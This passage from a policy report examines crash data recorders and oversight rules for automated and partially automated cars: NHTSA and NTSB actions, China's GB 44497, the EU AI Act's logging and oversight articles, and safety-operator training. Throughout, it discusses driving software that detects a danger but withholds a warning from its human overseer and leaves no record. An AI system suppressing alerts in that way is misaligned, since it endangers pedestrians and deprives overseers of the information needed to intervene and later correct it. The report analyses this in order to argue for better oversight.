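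That reply is convincing for a record of speed and braking, but less so for footage of a driver's face or of people on the pavement. Investigators can often learn what the software detected and whether it gave a warning without video, though, from an entry such as "pedestrian, 35 metres, no warning given", which reveals more about the car than about the driver.

Liability gives companies a reason to record less, but they also need good logs when they believe the driver was to blame. The collision snapshot from Key Largo helped the victims' lawyers persuade a jury that Tesla was partly at fault, while Tesla's defence relied on data showing that McGee had pressed the accelerator and received several alerts. A common rule is fairer than letting each company choose what suits it.

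Manufacturers can also argue that a detailed log would reveal trade secrets, such as how their software classifies objects and where it fails. That concern justifies restricting who can read the log, but it doesn't justify failing to keep one. NHTSA already has a procedure for companies to request confidential treatment of their submissions. Victims may also need access, which a court can order without making the data public.

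### Recorders for automated driving

Regulation 157 requires a separate recorder for automated driving, called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It records when the driving system was switched on or off, issued a takeover request, began an emergency manoeuvre or had a severe failure. Its main purpose is to establish whether the human or the system was driving.

Such a recorder would have helped investigators with some disputes, including whether a car asked its driver to take over. It would not help with detections that the software dismissed, because these trigger neither a request nor a manoeuvre. According to NHTSA, a group within the engineering association IEEE urged the agency to adopt a related standard. The group also wants encrypted keys that prevent outsiders from deleting or copying the data after a crash.

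China's GB 44497, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. It covers cars with automated driving at Level 3 and above, and requires them to record data about their surroundings as well as about the system and the driver. If the data include an object that the software recognised, an investigator can learn that the car detected it but alerted no one. The data would still not show whether the software predicted a collision. In Tempe, a list of objects without predicted paths would have greatly overstated what the software had worked out. The standard also excludes partial automation, so it would not have applied to the cars in Key Largo, San Antonio or Philadelphia.

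### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. It relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a partial-automation crash just because the car was towed away, but they must still report one that involves a death, an injury that needs hospital treatment, a deployed airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

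The order requires a company to report what happened and which kinds of data exist, but not to list what the software detected. The company could mention a suppressed warning in its description of the crash, but it may ask NHTSA to keep that description confidential.

A company also has to know about a crash before it can report it. Ford reported the Philadelphia crash only after the NTSB called. The car's emergency call had taken about seven minutes to complete, and the NTSB found that the call transmitted nothing about whether driver assistance was on. In San Antonio, the driver's distraction alerts were logged partly by chance, because the programme that logged them collected data from a limited number of randomly selected cars.

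### What the NTSB has asked for since 2017

In 2017 the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need to understand an automated system's part in a crash. It asked NHTSA to use those definitions as a benchmark for new cars, and to make sure investigators and regulators could readily obtain the data. It also wanted manufacturers to report the miles driven with such systems on, which NHTSA needed to calculate how often cars crash while using Autopilot.

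Nearly nine years later the NTSB (2026) closed all three recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded". In their place it recommended to NHTSA that cars capable of partial automation notify the manufacturer of any crash covered by the reporting order. It also recommended that these cars' event data recorders store at least whether the system was available and engaged, any failed attempts to switch it on, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in functions such as collision warning and automatic braking.

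In its letter of 14 April 2026, the NTSB asked for a reply within 90 days. NHTSA published its recorder rule five weeks after the letter, but the rule dealt with the timetable and added none of these items. In its proposal for the rule, NHTSA had said it was not requiring further data "at this time" and had encouraged manufacturers to add them voluntarily.

A record of alerts would settle many arguments. A recorder that kept the last 20 seconds would have stored the San Antonio driver's final distraction alert, 8 seconds before impact, but not the one 29 seconds before. The record should distinguish a request for an alert from a sound the driver could hear, because the Philadelphia data did not show whether a requested alert was audible.

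But the list does not include detections, so investigators still could not tell whether the software missed an obstacle or detected it and withheld a warning. NHTSA could fix this by adding each detection that the software discounted shortly before a crash, with its confidence level and the reason for withholding the alert.

### Logs and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats recording and supervision separately. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk and monitor it once it is in use. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a case like Key Largo, where the victims' lawyers took five and a half years to obtain the data.

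Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much.

Neither article expressly requires a live alert. Article 12 is about records, and a designer might satisfy Article 14 with a clear display or a reviewer who checks each decision. Still, Article 14 is hard to reconcile with a system that detects a serious danger and depends on its overseer to intervene, but does not inform them. An introductory passage of the Act supports this reading by calling for mechanisms that inform overseers so they can decide whether, when and how to intervene.

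It is less clear whether a developer has to log a detection that the system suppressed. The purpose of Article 12 suggests that they do if the detection points to a real risk, but the article contains no general list of events to log. Technical standards could settle the question by including suppressed alerts in such a list.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Articles 12 and 14 do not apply directly to cars, which the Act largely leaves to vehicle approval law.

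### Guidance for test drivers

Companies that test automated cars on public roads can follow two voluntary guides. SAE's J3018, revised in 2020, covers prototype cars with a driver on board. PAS 1884, which the British Standards Institution published in 2021, covers the people it calls safety operators. Both are mainly about selecting, training and managing these drivers and operators, including teaching them what the automated system can and cannot do.

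For a car like Uber's, this training would need to cover action suppression. An operator who knows that the car may delay braking for a second has good reason to act early instead of waiting to see what the car does. Many of the Volvo employees who hit an obstacle on the test track had made the mistake of waiting.

An operator cannot know from training when that second has begun, so a company that relies on the operator during the delay should also have the car signal when the delay starts.
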